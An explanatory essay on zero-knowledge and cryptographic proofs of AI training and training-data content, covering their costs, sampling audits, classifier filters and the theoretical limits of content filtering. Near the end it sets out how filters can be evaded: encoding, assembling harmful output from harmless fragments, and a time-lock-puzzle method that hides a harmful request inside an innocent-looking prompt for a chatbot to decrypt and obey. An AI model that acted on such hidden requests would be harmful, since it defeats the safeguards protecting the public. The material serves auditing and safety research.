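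These times are not directly comparable because zkDL and Kaizen prove the training of different networks, and Kaizen's time includes the recursion that keeps the regulator's work constant. At 15 minutes per update, proving the hypothetical laboratory's 119,000 updates would take 3.4 years, even if its model had only 10 million parameters.

The system in *zkLoRA*, now called VeriLoRA, can handle much larger models because, like *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, it proves low-rank fine-tuning. This leaves the original weights fixed, so the prover can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey that shares an author with *zkLoRA*, reports that opening the fixed weights of a 13-billion-parameter model took about 12.4 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. The work on intermediate values grew with the input. At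 2,048 tokens, one update took 327 seconds to prove and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte accelerator has.

According to Xia and colleagues, proving an update with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. At that ratio, proving a three-month training run would occupy the same hardware for about 250 years. The ratio would probably be higher for full training, since the prover would have to account for changes to every weight.

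Verification is also slow in this system. In the survey's measurements, it took 14 to 31 per cent as long as proving, or roughly 140 to 310 times as long as the update itself. A regulator with access to the data could check the update faster by repeating it. The proof's advantage here is privacy, because the regulator can check the update without access to the data.

### The arithmetic on accelerators

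All these systems prove calculations in a finite field, where addition is exact and the order of terms makes no difference. Accelerators usually use floating-point numbers, and the rounding that makes honest replays disagree is also a problem for these proofs. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has so few digits that 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 a hundred times therefore gives 256, but adding the hundred ones together first gives 356. Accelerators reduce this problem by keeping running totals in a more precise 32-bit format, but they do not remove it.

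Existing provers avoid this kind of rounding by converting the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary places, and then proving the converted calculation. If the laboratory trained its released model in ordinary floating point, the proof applies to slightly different weights. The laboratory could instead train with the converted calculation and release that model. The proof would then apply to the released weights, but the laboratory would give up arithmetic that its accelerators perform quickly, and the model might lose some accuracy.

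Proving the floating-point calculation directly is difficult because the usual shortcuts depend on exact arithmetic. For example, to check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, a verifier can pick a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Cv. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of the 69 billion needed to compute AB directly. But with floating-point numbers, rounding errors make the two sides differ, so the check would reject a correctly computed C.

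### A blueprint for frontier models

In June 2026, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way around these obstacles in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their own design, which nobody has built, would cost far less because it proves only a random sample of the calculations and uses the accelerator's own rounding rules.

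Before training, the laboratory publishes a single commitment to three things:

> h = H(H(specification) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of W₀)

The specification describes one complete update, including the model's layers, the optimiser, the random seeds, and the order in which the accelerators add numbers. It remains secret to protect the model's design. To tie this commitment to real hardware, the auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The laboratory then trains on them for one update and proves that it did so correctly.

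During the run, the accelerators hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every update and add the hashes to a chain. The laboratory could fabricate a consistent chain for a run that never took place, so the auditor also installs network taps, passive devices that hash the traffic between machines. The taps also let the auditor count these exchanges, and any undeclared updates that used the network would raise the count.

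The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after the laboratory's record is final. The seed determines which updates, layers and individual numbers the laboratory must prove. For each challenge:

1. The laboratory loads the saved weights and repeats the chosen calculation on its own accelerators.
2. It passes the resulting numbers privately to a public checking program, which runs inside a proof system known as a zero-knowledge virtual machine.
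3. The program confirms that the numbers match the hashes from training, and recomputes the sampled results with BF16 rounding.
4. If a number also travelled between machines, the program confirms that the same number appears in the tap's record.
5. The auditor receives a proof that all these checks passed, but none of the numbers.

For each matrix product, the auditor samples 4,605 entries. If one per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of missing them rises to 63 per cent. Peigné and colleagues note that larger samples would catch smaller changes but would take more computation.

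Checking only a sample of updates leaves a larger gap. If the auditor samples 1,000 of 100,000 updates and one per cent of all updates are false, the chance of missing every false one is only about 4 in 100,000. But if only one update is false, the auditor has a one per cent chance of sampling it, the same as in a replay audit with the same sampling rate. Peigné and colleagues therefore call their design "detection-grade". The auditor can also check whether inputs came from the committed dataset, which takes little computation. Peigné and colleagues calculate that 49 such checks would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing a laboratory that used 10 per cent more data than it declared. By the same formula, an equal chance of detecting 250 undeclared documents among 500 million would require about 9 million checks.

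Most of the published figures are estimates. They mainly concern a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on a budget of $100 million:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight accelerators |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes optimised software |
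| Total added cost of training | About 2–10% | Estimate |
| Proof of one full update | 7 hours on 1,024 accelerators, about $14,000 | Estimate |
| All challenges in a run of 100,000 updates | About $326,000 | Estimate for one mix of challenges |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months, or mid-2029 | Estimate |

The measured slowdown rose with training sequence length, from 1.6 per cent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 per cent at 8,192. The $326,000 budget covers thousands of small challenges but only ten full updates. Proving 1,000 full updates would cost about $14 million, so the low price and the strongest detection figures apply to different audit plans.

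The greatest technical uncertainty is the backward pass. zkDL, Kaizen and VeriLoRA already prove backward passes in finite-field arithmetic, but Peigné and colleagues know of no such proof for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with one million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force a redesign.

Hardware faults could also make an honest laboratory look dishonest. The blueprint estimates that a run of this size would suffer 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault. If each error affected a different update, a sample of 1,000 updates would include, on average, one to ten that an honest laboratory could not reproduce. A dishonest laboratory could blame such a fault for a deliberate change, and no established test can distinguish the two.

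The blueprint covers only the pre-training of dense models. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, and a dense model uses all its weights for every token. The blueprint does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts architectures are increasingly important for leading models. The taps also cannot capture traffic between accelerators inside one machine.

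### Weaker statements under the same name

Some systems called "proofs of training" do not prove how the laboratory trained the model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the finished weights lie close to the best possible weights for the committed dataset:

> ‖W\* − W_best‖ ≤ ε

The method applies to convex problems, in which the error is shaped like a bowl and all local minimums are equally low. If the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, the distance from the model's parameters to the lowest point is at most the length of the gradient at those parameters divided by μ. A single gradient can therefore bound the distance, however many updates the laboratory made, so this kind of proof can be much smaller than a proof of the whole training run.

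Tan and colleagues also chose this approach for security, because a prover who picks the random seed can bias the model while performing every update correctly, and a proof of the procedure would not expose the bias. For a convex problem, their proof is in some ways more useful than a history of the run, because it limits how far undeclared data could have moved the final weights. But the error of a large neural network is not convex, so the method does not extend to language models.

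*zkLLMPoT* is designed for language models but proves something different. The auditor first chooses a measure of performance, and the laboratory commits to its finished weights. Only then does the auditor choose a set of test texts S, so the laboratory cannot adjust the weights to suit them. The laboratory proves that the model's score is:

> v = L(f(S, W\*))

Here f is the model's calculation and L is the chosen measure, such as prediction error. The statement leaves out the training corpus and the backward pass, so the work of proving it does not depend on the length of training. For a text of 512 tokens, proving the operations covered by the benchmarks took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

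A regulator could use this to confirm a performance claim without seeing the weights, but not to confirm where the training data came from, since a model trained partly on other data could have the same score as one trained only on the approved corpus. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a single text and treat an unusually low error as a sign of memorisation. The score would be reliable, but inferring from it that the text was in the training data would have the usual weaknesses of membership inference.

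### The corpus as bytes

Even if someone solved all these problems and the laboratory could prove every update with little computation, the statement would still be true if the corpus C already held hazardous text when the laboratory computed the root r. The statement uses C only to calculate r and to run the computation Train, and both treat C as a string of bytes.

If a developer trained on the corpus it committed to, completeness requires the regulator's check to accept the proof. Zero knowledge prevents the regulator from learning anything about the text from the proof. Given two corpora of the same size, one harmless and one hazardous, the regulator would see two valid proofs and could not tell which was which. A better proof system would not change this, because it follows from properties that the proof is supposed to have.

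The literature treats the choice of data as a separate matter. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes zero-knowledge certificates of how well a model performs on new data. It makes its claims relative to a committed dataset and excludes attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges that dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives a similar example outside training, in which a cryptographic tool can confirm that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website but cannot confirm that it is raining.

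The regulator could learn about the text from the proof itself only by adding a condition on C that a program can check, such as the absence of listed phrases.

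## Content claims that reduce to a computation

A laboratory can prove a content claim if a public program can settle it from the bytes alone. Let F be a program that reads a document and returns 1 if the document breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The claim is then:

> For every i from 1 to N, F(dᵢ) = 0.

F can be as simple as comparing two numbers or as large as a neural network. Suppose a rule bans every document that reveals when a certain library closes on Sundays, which serves here as a harmless stand-in for hazardous text.

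### One absent document

The regulator holds a document e that reads "The library closes at noon on Sundays", and wants to know whether the corpus contains it. In an ordinary Merkle tree, e could be at any position. The laboratory therefore builds a sorted tree. It computes the digest kᵢ = H(dᵢ) of each document, puts the digests in ascending order, and uses H(0x00 ‖ kᵢ) as the leaves. With eight documents, and two-digit numbers in place of real digests, the list might be:

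> 07, 19, 23, 41, 58, 66, 80, 94

Suppose e has the digest 50. The laboratory reveals the digests 41 and 58 with their inclusion proofs, which are h₃, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈ for the fourth leaf, and h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄ for the fifth. The regulator recomputes the root from each and sees from the order of the siblings that the two leaves are adjacent. Because the list is sorted, 50 would have to appear between them, so e is absent. For 500 million documents, the two proofs contain 58 hashes, or 1,856 bytes.

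The argument fails if the list is out of order. A dishonest laboratory could put 50 in the last position, in place of 94, and the proof that 50 is absent, which uses 41 and 58, would still pass. Random checks of neighbouring leaves would probably miss one misplaced digest among 500 million, so someone has to check the order of the whole list once. A sparse Merkle tree avoids this check by giving every possible digest its own fixed place. Almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ places are empty, and the laboratory proves that e is absent by opening e's place to show that it is empty.

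If the laboratory has already published a root r over salted documents, it must also prove that both trees cover the same documents. Otherwise it could leave e out of the new tree. Each query to the sorted tree also reveals the unsalted digests of two neighbours, and anyone can test guesses against them.

Zero-knowledge sets, devised by Micali, Rabin and Kilian, remove this leak. They let the holder of a committed set prove whether an item is in the set without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) applies them to a bank that suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records, the company commits to its training data, and an auditor checks each training example against the bank's set. Each check adds 20 kilobytes of proof and 4.5 milliseconds, however large the dataset is. At that rate, 500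 million checks would take 26 days on one machine and produce 10 terabytes of proofs. The protocol uses two different commitments to the training data and doesn't yet prove that they cover the same data. The laboratory has the same problem with its two trees.

### Lists of documents and phrases

The laboratory can show that no document matches a list of banned digests by repeating the absence proof for each entry. A list of 10,000 documents needs about 19 megabytes of proofs. The test finds only exact copies, unless the laboratory converts text to lowercase and removes extra spaces before hashing, in which case it also finds copies that differ only in those ways.

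Checking a document for a list of banned phrases requires more work, because a phrase can begin anywhere. Suppose the list contains only the word "noon". A program reads one character at a time and tracks how many letters of "noon" it has just matched. For the text "no noon", the count runs 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and a 4 means the word is present. A public table gives the next count for every combination of count and character. The laboratory proves that each step agrees with the table and that the count never reaches 4. A longer list needs a larger table but still takes one lookup per byte.

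The corpus has about two trillion bytes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models that handles about 1.2 billion table lookups a second on one accelerator, so the lookups alone might take half an hour. Showing that the text lies under r would take longer. If the laboratory built its tree with the hash function BLAKE3, the corpus would need about 33 billion hash steps. Solberg measured 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds of proving time per step, which gives a total of half a day to a day. These figures are extrapolated from a different task, but they suggest that a laboratory could feasibly prove a phrase test on the whole corpus.

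The token hashes in Training Witnesses support a similar search for a known passage in the record of a training run.

### Counts by source

If each leaf includes a source tag, the laboratory can prove how many documents carry each tag:

> count(s) = the number of positions i for which tagᵢ = s

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* attaches committed counters to the dataset for this purpose, and they can also cover labels and document lengths. The regulator could learn, without seeing any documents, that 40 million carry the tag "encyclopedia" and none carries "virology journal". The proof cannot detect a wrong tag, as with the scheme's limits on training examples.

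A publisher's digital signature makes a tag harder to fake, and a program can check the signature. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* leaves the authenticity of a committed dataset to external authentication of this kind, trusted sources or additional proofs. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves a dataset's provenance without proving the whole training run, and notes that existing proofs of training don't cryptographically guarantee that the data came from approved sources. A valid signature would show that the publisher released the text, but the regulator would still have to judge whether that publisher ever prints what the rule bans.

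### A classifier with a fixed hash

A trained classifier comes closest to the claim the regulator wants. It reads a document and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the text looks more hazardous. The two sides agree on a threshold t and publish the hash of the classifier's weights, so that nobody can replace it later. The laboratory can then prove this sentence:

> For every d in the corpus, score(d) < t.

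The regulator wanted this one:

> For every d in the corpus, d is not hazardous.

Proving that every document in the corpus scores below t shows that the corpus contains no hazardous documents only if every hazardous document scores t or more. A proof of the classifier's arithmetic can't establish this, because the arithmetic can be correct even when the classification is wrong. Suppose the laboratory collected 1,000 hazardous documents and the classifier misses 5 per cent of them. The laboratory deletes the 950 that score t or more, publishes r, and proves that every remaining document passes. The proof is valid, but the corpus still contains 50 hazardous documents. The classifier may also have rejected thousands of harmless texts, and the proof doesn't show how many.

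The library rule shows how each test can fail. A paraphrase of e might read "On Sundays the library shuts at twelve", and a translation might read "La bibliothèque ferme à midi le dimanche". A false source tag might label e as a cooking article.

| Test | Paraphrase | Translation | False source tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned digests | Passes | Passes | Still caught, if the digest covers only the text |
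| Banned phrase "closes at noon" | Passes | Passes, unless the list has the French phrase | Still caught |
| No documents tagged "library notices" | Passes if the tag is different | Passes if the tag is different | Passes |
| Classifier | Depends on what it learned | Depends on the languages it learned | Still caught, if it ignores tags |

If a banned text passes the check, the laboratory can still produce a valid proof. Of the four checks, only the classifier might recognise a banned text that has been reworded, and the proof does not show how often it does.

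Proof systems also tend to need a classifier that uses whole-number arithmetic. Solberg converted a 32.5-billion-parameter language model to this form, and its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. On a standard multiple-choice exam, the converted model scored 81.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original. The regulator should therefore measure the error rate of the converted classifier, which is the one used in the proof.

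A laboratory that knows the classifier can also work around it, for example by rewriting each rejected document until it passes. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a related weakness in cryptographic audits of finished models in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. Their attacker, who knew the audit questions in advance and forged training data to suit them, could certify a model as over 99 per cent accurate on the audit set when it was less than 30 per cent accurate on new samples of the same kind. They reviewed nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly open to such attacks. Their remedy is to test on data independent of the model and its training data.

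The regulator could apply this by keeping its classifier secret until the laboratory has published r. But an honest laboratory couldn't use the classifier to clean its corpus beforehand, so a few of its documents would probably fail. The rule would have to allow for a few failures.

### ZKAudit: proving any function on request

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system that treats all of these tests alike. ZKAudit has two stages:

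1. The developer commits to the dataset, takes the training order from a public source of randomness, and trains the model. It then publishes a commitment to the final weights, with zero-knowledge proofs that each update followed from the committed data.
2. Anyone may later propose a function F of the data and the weights. The developer computes F privately and publishes the result with a proof. The proof also hashes the weights again, to show that they are the ones from the first stage.

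F could be any of the programs described here. The developer can refuse a request, and would presumably refuse a function that prints the whole dataset.

The training proofs use fixed-point numbers, which makes rounding important. Earlier provers always rounded a quotient down. ZKAudit rounds a/c to the nearest whole number b by proving that:

> 2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 7/4, b is 2 and r is 2. This change raised the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 11.3 percentage points. Proving one update on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. On three image collections, the resulting models were 0.5 to 0.7 points less accurate than models trained in ordinary arithmetic.

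Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced four kinds of audit at cloud rates:

| Audit | What F computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where an item ranks among a random sample of a recommender's items | $0.42 for 600 samples, $10.59 for 14,979 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change after retraining on altered inputs | $8,456 |
| Copyright | Whether any training image resembles a rights holder's image | $108 |
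| Demographic | Summary statistics of the people in the data | $108 |

The copyright audit is the example most similar to a hazard filter. A neural network turns each of 1,020 flower photographs into a list of features, and the developer proves that none of these lists is close to the protected image's list. The network determines which images count as close, so a copy would pass if its features differed enough from the original's. The audit cost about 10 cents per image. At that rate, auditing 500 million documents would cost about $50 million, although a text classifier could cost much more or much less to run.

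ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against data poisoning. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say a complete audit needs separate proofs that the input data are valid and that the developer prepared them correctly. They demonstrated the system on image classifiers and small recommenders, and left language models to future work.

Most research from 2025 and 2026 has sped up proofs of either training or running a finished model, but not both. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining the two in their blueprint for frontier training. Before training, the laboratory would add a list of claims to its commitment, including the hash of a public filter and a limit on the share of data that the filter flags. It would later prove that a random sample of the data stays within the limit. Nobody has yet measured how much overhead this would add.

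### The cost of proving a whole filter run

Suppose that proving one classifier score takes 50 seconds, which is in line with the timings that Liang and colleagues report for short texts and models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The whole corpus then takes:

> 500,000,000 × 50 seconds = 25 billion seconds, or about 800 machine-years

A thousand machines could finish in about ten months. The documents are independent of one another, so the work divides easily.

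Two systems published in November 2026 suggest that the figure could fall. Solberg's prover, running on one accelerator, took 92.5 seconds to prove a 32.5-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, a 2024 system, partly because of newer hardware. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 110 tokens a second for FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

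| Basis for the estimate | Machine-years for 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds per document | About 800 |
| Sable with its 32.5-billion-parameter model | About 360 |
| FlashProve with its 400-billion-parameter model | About 145 |
| Sable's speed scaled down to a 1-billion-parameter filter | About 11 |

The last figure is the least certain because Solberg measured only models with 30 billion parameters or more, and some of the prover's work doesn't shrink in proportion to the model.

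The laboratory wants to hide the documents and may be willing to publish the filter, but neither system ensures that the documents stay hidden. FlashProve conceals the model's weights, but the person checking a proof needs the prompt, which here would be the document. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and they reveal values computed from the model's intermediate results. They are also large, at 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens. With the 32.5-billion-parameter model, the proofs for the whole corpus would fill about 17 petabytes, and checking them would take one processor core about 73 years. Solberg plans to compress the proofs by proving that the checking program accepts them, but has built only part of that system.

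### Cheaper checks and what they leave to trust

The regulator could instead run the filter itself. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation they cover, so a small filter that takes 11 machine-years to prove would take about three months to run on one accelerator. As it ran the filter, the regulator would hash each document and check that the hashes produce r. It would need to trust only its own computers and the hash function. But it would see all 500 million documents, and the laboratory would have to trust it to keep them secret. Customers and foreign governments would have to take the regulator's word for the result. The regulator and the laboratory should also agree to use whole-number arithmetic, so that rounding differences between machines don't change the result for a borderline document.

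If the laboratory runs the filter in a trusted execution environment on its own premises, the documents never leave the building. The program reads every document, recomputes r, and signs a statement that all scores were below t. This again takes about as much computation as an ordinary run of the filter. The regulator must trust the chipmaker's keys and whoever has physical access to the machine, and one forged attestation would clear the whole corpus.

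A proof on a random sample keeps the documents secret without relying on special hardware, but it proves a weaker sentence. Let p be the share of the corpus that the filter would flag. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to limit p with Hoeffding's inequality, which for a sample of n documents gives:

> Pr[share flagged in the sample ≤ p − ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The laboratory must prove the scores of about 23,000 documents to be 99 per cent sure that p is less than one percentage point above the sample's share. At 50 seconds each, this takes 13 days on one machine. If the filter flags nothing in the sample, the formula used for replayed updates gives a tighter limit. Proving the scores of 4,603 documents, which takes less than three days, is then enough to rule out a share above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence.

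In this corpus, 0.1 per cent is 500,000 documents. Finding at least one of 250 flagged documents with 99 per cent confidence would take about 9 million checks, the same number as for undeclared documents. Proving that many scores would take about 15 machine-years.

The regulator also has to trust that the sample was drawn at random. As with the order of the training data, it should add its own random number after the laboratory has published r and count a withdrawn attempt as a failure. Otherwise, a laboratory with 0.1 per cent of its corpus flagged could keep requesting new samples of 4,603 and would get one with nothing flagged after about a hundred attempts on average.

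## Content claims that depend on judgement

When a laboratory proves that its corpus passes a phrase-list or classifier check, the laboratory and the verifier have already agreed on a program that decides every case. Nobody has such a program for the claim "this corpus contains no hazardous biology text".

### Why the claim has no proof

The argument has four steps:

1. A proof system can prove only formal statements. For a claim about content, that requires a rule that returns 0 or 1 for every document.
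2. Whether a document is hazardous depends on facts outside its bytes, including who reads it, what that reader can already find elsewhere, and which other documents the reader has.
3. A rule that examines only the bytes therefore makes a different claim from the one the regulator has in mind.
4. Whether the two claims are close enough is a question about the world, which people have to judge from evidence.

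The judgement depends mostly on facts outside the document. For example, under a rule against revealing when a library closes on Sundays, the sentence "The library closes when the market does" breaks the rule only if the reader knows the market's hours. If another document gives the market's Sunday closing time as noon, the two documents together reveal the answer, though each is harmless alone. If a notice on the library door already gives the hours, neither document reveals anything new to the town.

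How dangerous a biology text is also depends on who reads it. A paragraph on growing a virus may tell a specialist nothing new and be too hard for a schoolchild to follow, yet solve the one problem holding up a dangerous amateur. The right judgement can also change when the text doesn't, for example when another laboratory publishes a missing step.

To write the outside facts into the rule, the regulator would need a formal description of every relevant reader's skills, a record of everything in print, and a theory of what a person can do after reading a text. Checking combinations of documents adds a problem of scale. A corpus of 500 million documents contains about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take four years to check at a billion pairs a second. Checking every group of three at that speed would take about 660 million years.

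As with the classifier, passing the agreed rule guarantees that a corpus has no hazardous documents only if the rule flags all such documents. If H is the set of hazardous documents, as before, and L is the set that the rule flags, this condition is H ⊆ L. Nobody can prove it, because H has no formal definition. The mismatch between a formal rule and what people meant by it is called the specification gap.

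A law could close the gap by defining "hazardous biology text" as any text that a named classifier scores above 0.5. The laboratory could then prove the claim in full. But the legislature would have changed what the term means, and someone would still have to judge whether the new definition protects anyone.

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that no specification of harm can be complete if harm is defined outside the specification. That condition holds here because the regulator cares about what happens in the world. His argument does not rule out incomplete specifications that are still useful. *The Missing Layer* (2026) covers the practical work of turning human intentions into rules that machines can check, which it describes as a field that has not yet matured into an engineering discipline.

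### Dickson's critique and the replies

Researchers have had a similar dispute about proving AI systems safe. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesizers should run only with a proof of safety. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to symbols and rules, but the harms people fear happen in the physical world.

One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing computer's design was free of internal errors. Their analysis did not cover whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

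A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body. Dickson compares such a model with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

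The case for proving a text harmless is weaker still. DNA acts on cells through chemistry, which scientists partly understand, but a text does harm only if someone reads it, understands it and acts on it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a reply by a co-author of one of the proposals that Dickson criticised. Guaranteed Safe AI combines a mathematical model of the world, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that checks an AI system's outputs against both. The reply grants that every guarantee is relative to the model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as its errors are on the safe side, which is called sound overapproximation. For example, a model that only specifies that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature.

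For viruses, the reply proposes comparing every protein a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect people. This avoids simulating a body, but it would also ban some useful gene therapies.

A laboratory could take the same approach to its corpus by making L much larger than H. It could remove every document that mentions a virus, or all of biology. The wider the ban, the more plausible it is that H ⊆ L, and removing every document would guarantee it. But in the virus test, the rule is connected to the harm by a theory of how viruses enter cells, which biologists can check by experiment. There is no comparable theory of what people can learn from a text. For example, a brewing manual that never mentions viruses might still explain how to run a large fermentation tank.

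The reply concedes something close to this. It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and software, but not for chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety "seems intractable in this context". The same difficulty would apply to a corpus of 500 million documents, which is also natural language.

The paper also points out, more usefully for the regulator, that people can inspect a written specification and use AI tools to search for cases it gets wrong. If the laboratory publishes its rule, outsiders can look for hazardous texts that would pass. Each one they find shows that H ⊆ L is false and suggests a correction to the rule, but finding none doesn't show that H ⊆ L is true.

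Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of every statement that follows logically from a given set of axioms in first-order logic. Omohundro overstated this when he replied to Dickson that the theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that a system really has. Somebody must first write down both the statement and the axioms. This can be done for "no document contains this phrase", but the theorem can't be applied to "no document is hazardous" because that claim has no formal statement.

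Omohundro's other answer is that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. A laboratory could follow this advice by training only on simple, uniform records such as weather tables, for which a short rule would be convincing, but this would not produce a general-purpose language model.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification gives a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. For the corpus, H ⊆ L is one of those assumptions.

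### What undecidability rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that it is mathematically impossible for filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs to sort text by meaning. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a list of banned words, from semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for breaking the law.

The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it. Chatbots can write programs, and by this theorem no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into malware and harmless code.

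Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every possible program, but people can still prove things about a particular program. Popular accounts of such results often miss this distinction. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, criticises press reports that took a paper of this kind to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. Glukhov and colleagues themselves note that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length.

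A content claim about a fixed corpus is decidable in the technical sense if every document either is or isn't hazardous. The laboratory's 500 million documents need one verdict each. At one bit per verdict, the correct verdicts fit in a 62.5-megabyte table, and a trivial program can look up the answer for any document. But 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different tables are possible, and the correct one can't be derived mathematically, so people who understand biology have to fill it in.

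The table would cover only this corpus. A table covering every possible text of 4,000 bytes would also be finite, but nobody could ever write it because it would need about 10⁹⁶³³ entries.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit that more computing power cannot remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any fixed and sound verification system, the paper finds a level of complexity above which the system cannot certify cases even when they comply with the policy. Because the limit concerns one system applied to ever more complex cases, two parties could still add a table of verdicts for one finite corpus, although someone would still have to supply the verdicts.

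#### Codes and fragments

Glukhov and colleagues' second result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded if the recipient can decode it. In one of their examples, the code shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. For any acceptable text x and any forbidden text y, some code turns y into x. If the recipient might know that code, x might be an encoding of y, so the filter must forbid x too. This applies to every text, so the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

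The proof is valid, but it allows any code, including one that pairs "Good morning" with a complete recipe for a pathogen. Anyone who holds that code already has the recipe, so "Good morning" adds nothing. The result matters in practice only for codes much shorter than the texts they hide, such as a letter shift or an encryption key. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would normally have to choose a code without knowing the output.

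For a corpus, this result suggests that a claim about hazardous content should specify the reader. Every document is hazardous to someone who might know any code. But if the reader can undo only a stated list of encodings, a program can undo each one and test the decoded text. A laboratory can also remove any document that its reviewers cannot read. Glukhov and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which a system may use only texts from a list approved beforehand. That would badly restrict a chatbot, but a committed corpus is already an approved list.

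In the third argument, a user gets around a filter without codes, by asking a chatbot for several harmless pieces and joining them. For instance, the user might separately request a program that records keystrokes in a file, a program that sends a file over the internet, and an email that persuades someone to install software. Together they make a tool for stealing passwords, but a filter that judges each answer separately passes all three.

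This argument applies to training data more directly than the other two, because a model is designed to learn from all the documents, and a user can later ask it to combine what they contain. Even accurate verdicts on each document therefore don't show that the model will learn nothing hazardous from the corpus as a whole.

### Hidden messages that filters cannot find

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography instead of undecidability to prove that, for some chatbots, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

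Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In one version, the solver must find the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Suppose n is 77, the starting number is 2, and there are ten squarings. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, reaching 16 at the tenth step. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can instead divide 2¹⁰ by 6 × 10, take the remainder, 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With a very large n and billions of squarings, only someone who knows the factors can avoid the long calculation.

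The attack on prompt filters has three stages:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. A small language model writes an innocent-looking prompt. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and the attacker supplies the puzzle and the encrypted request in their place. The prompt reads like any other from that model.
3. The chatbot works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

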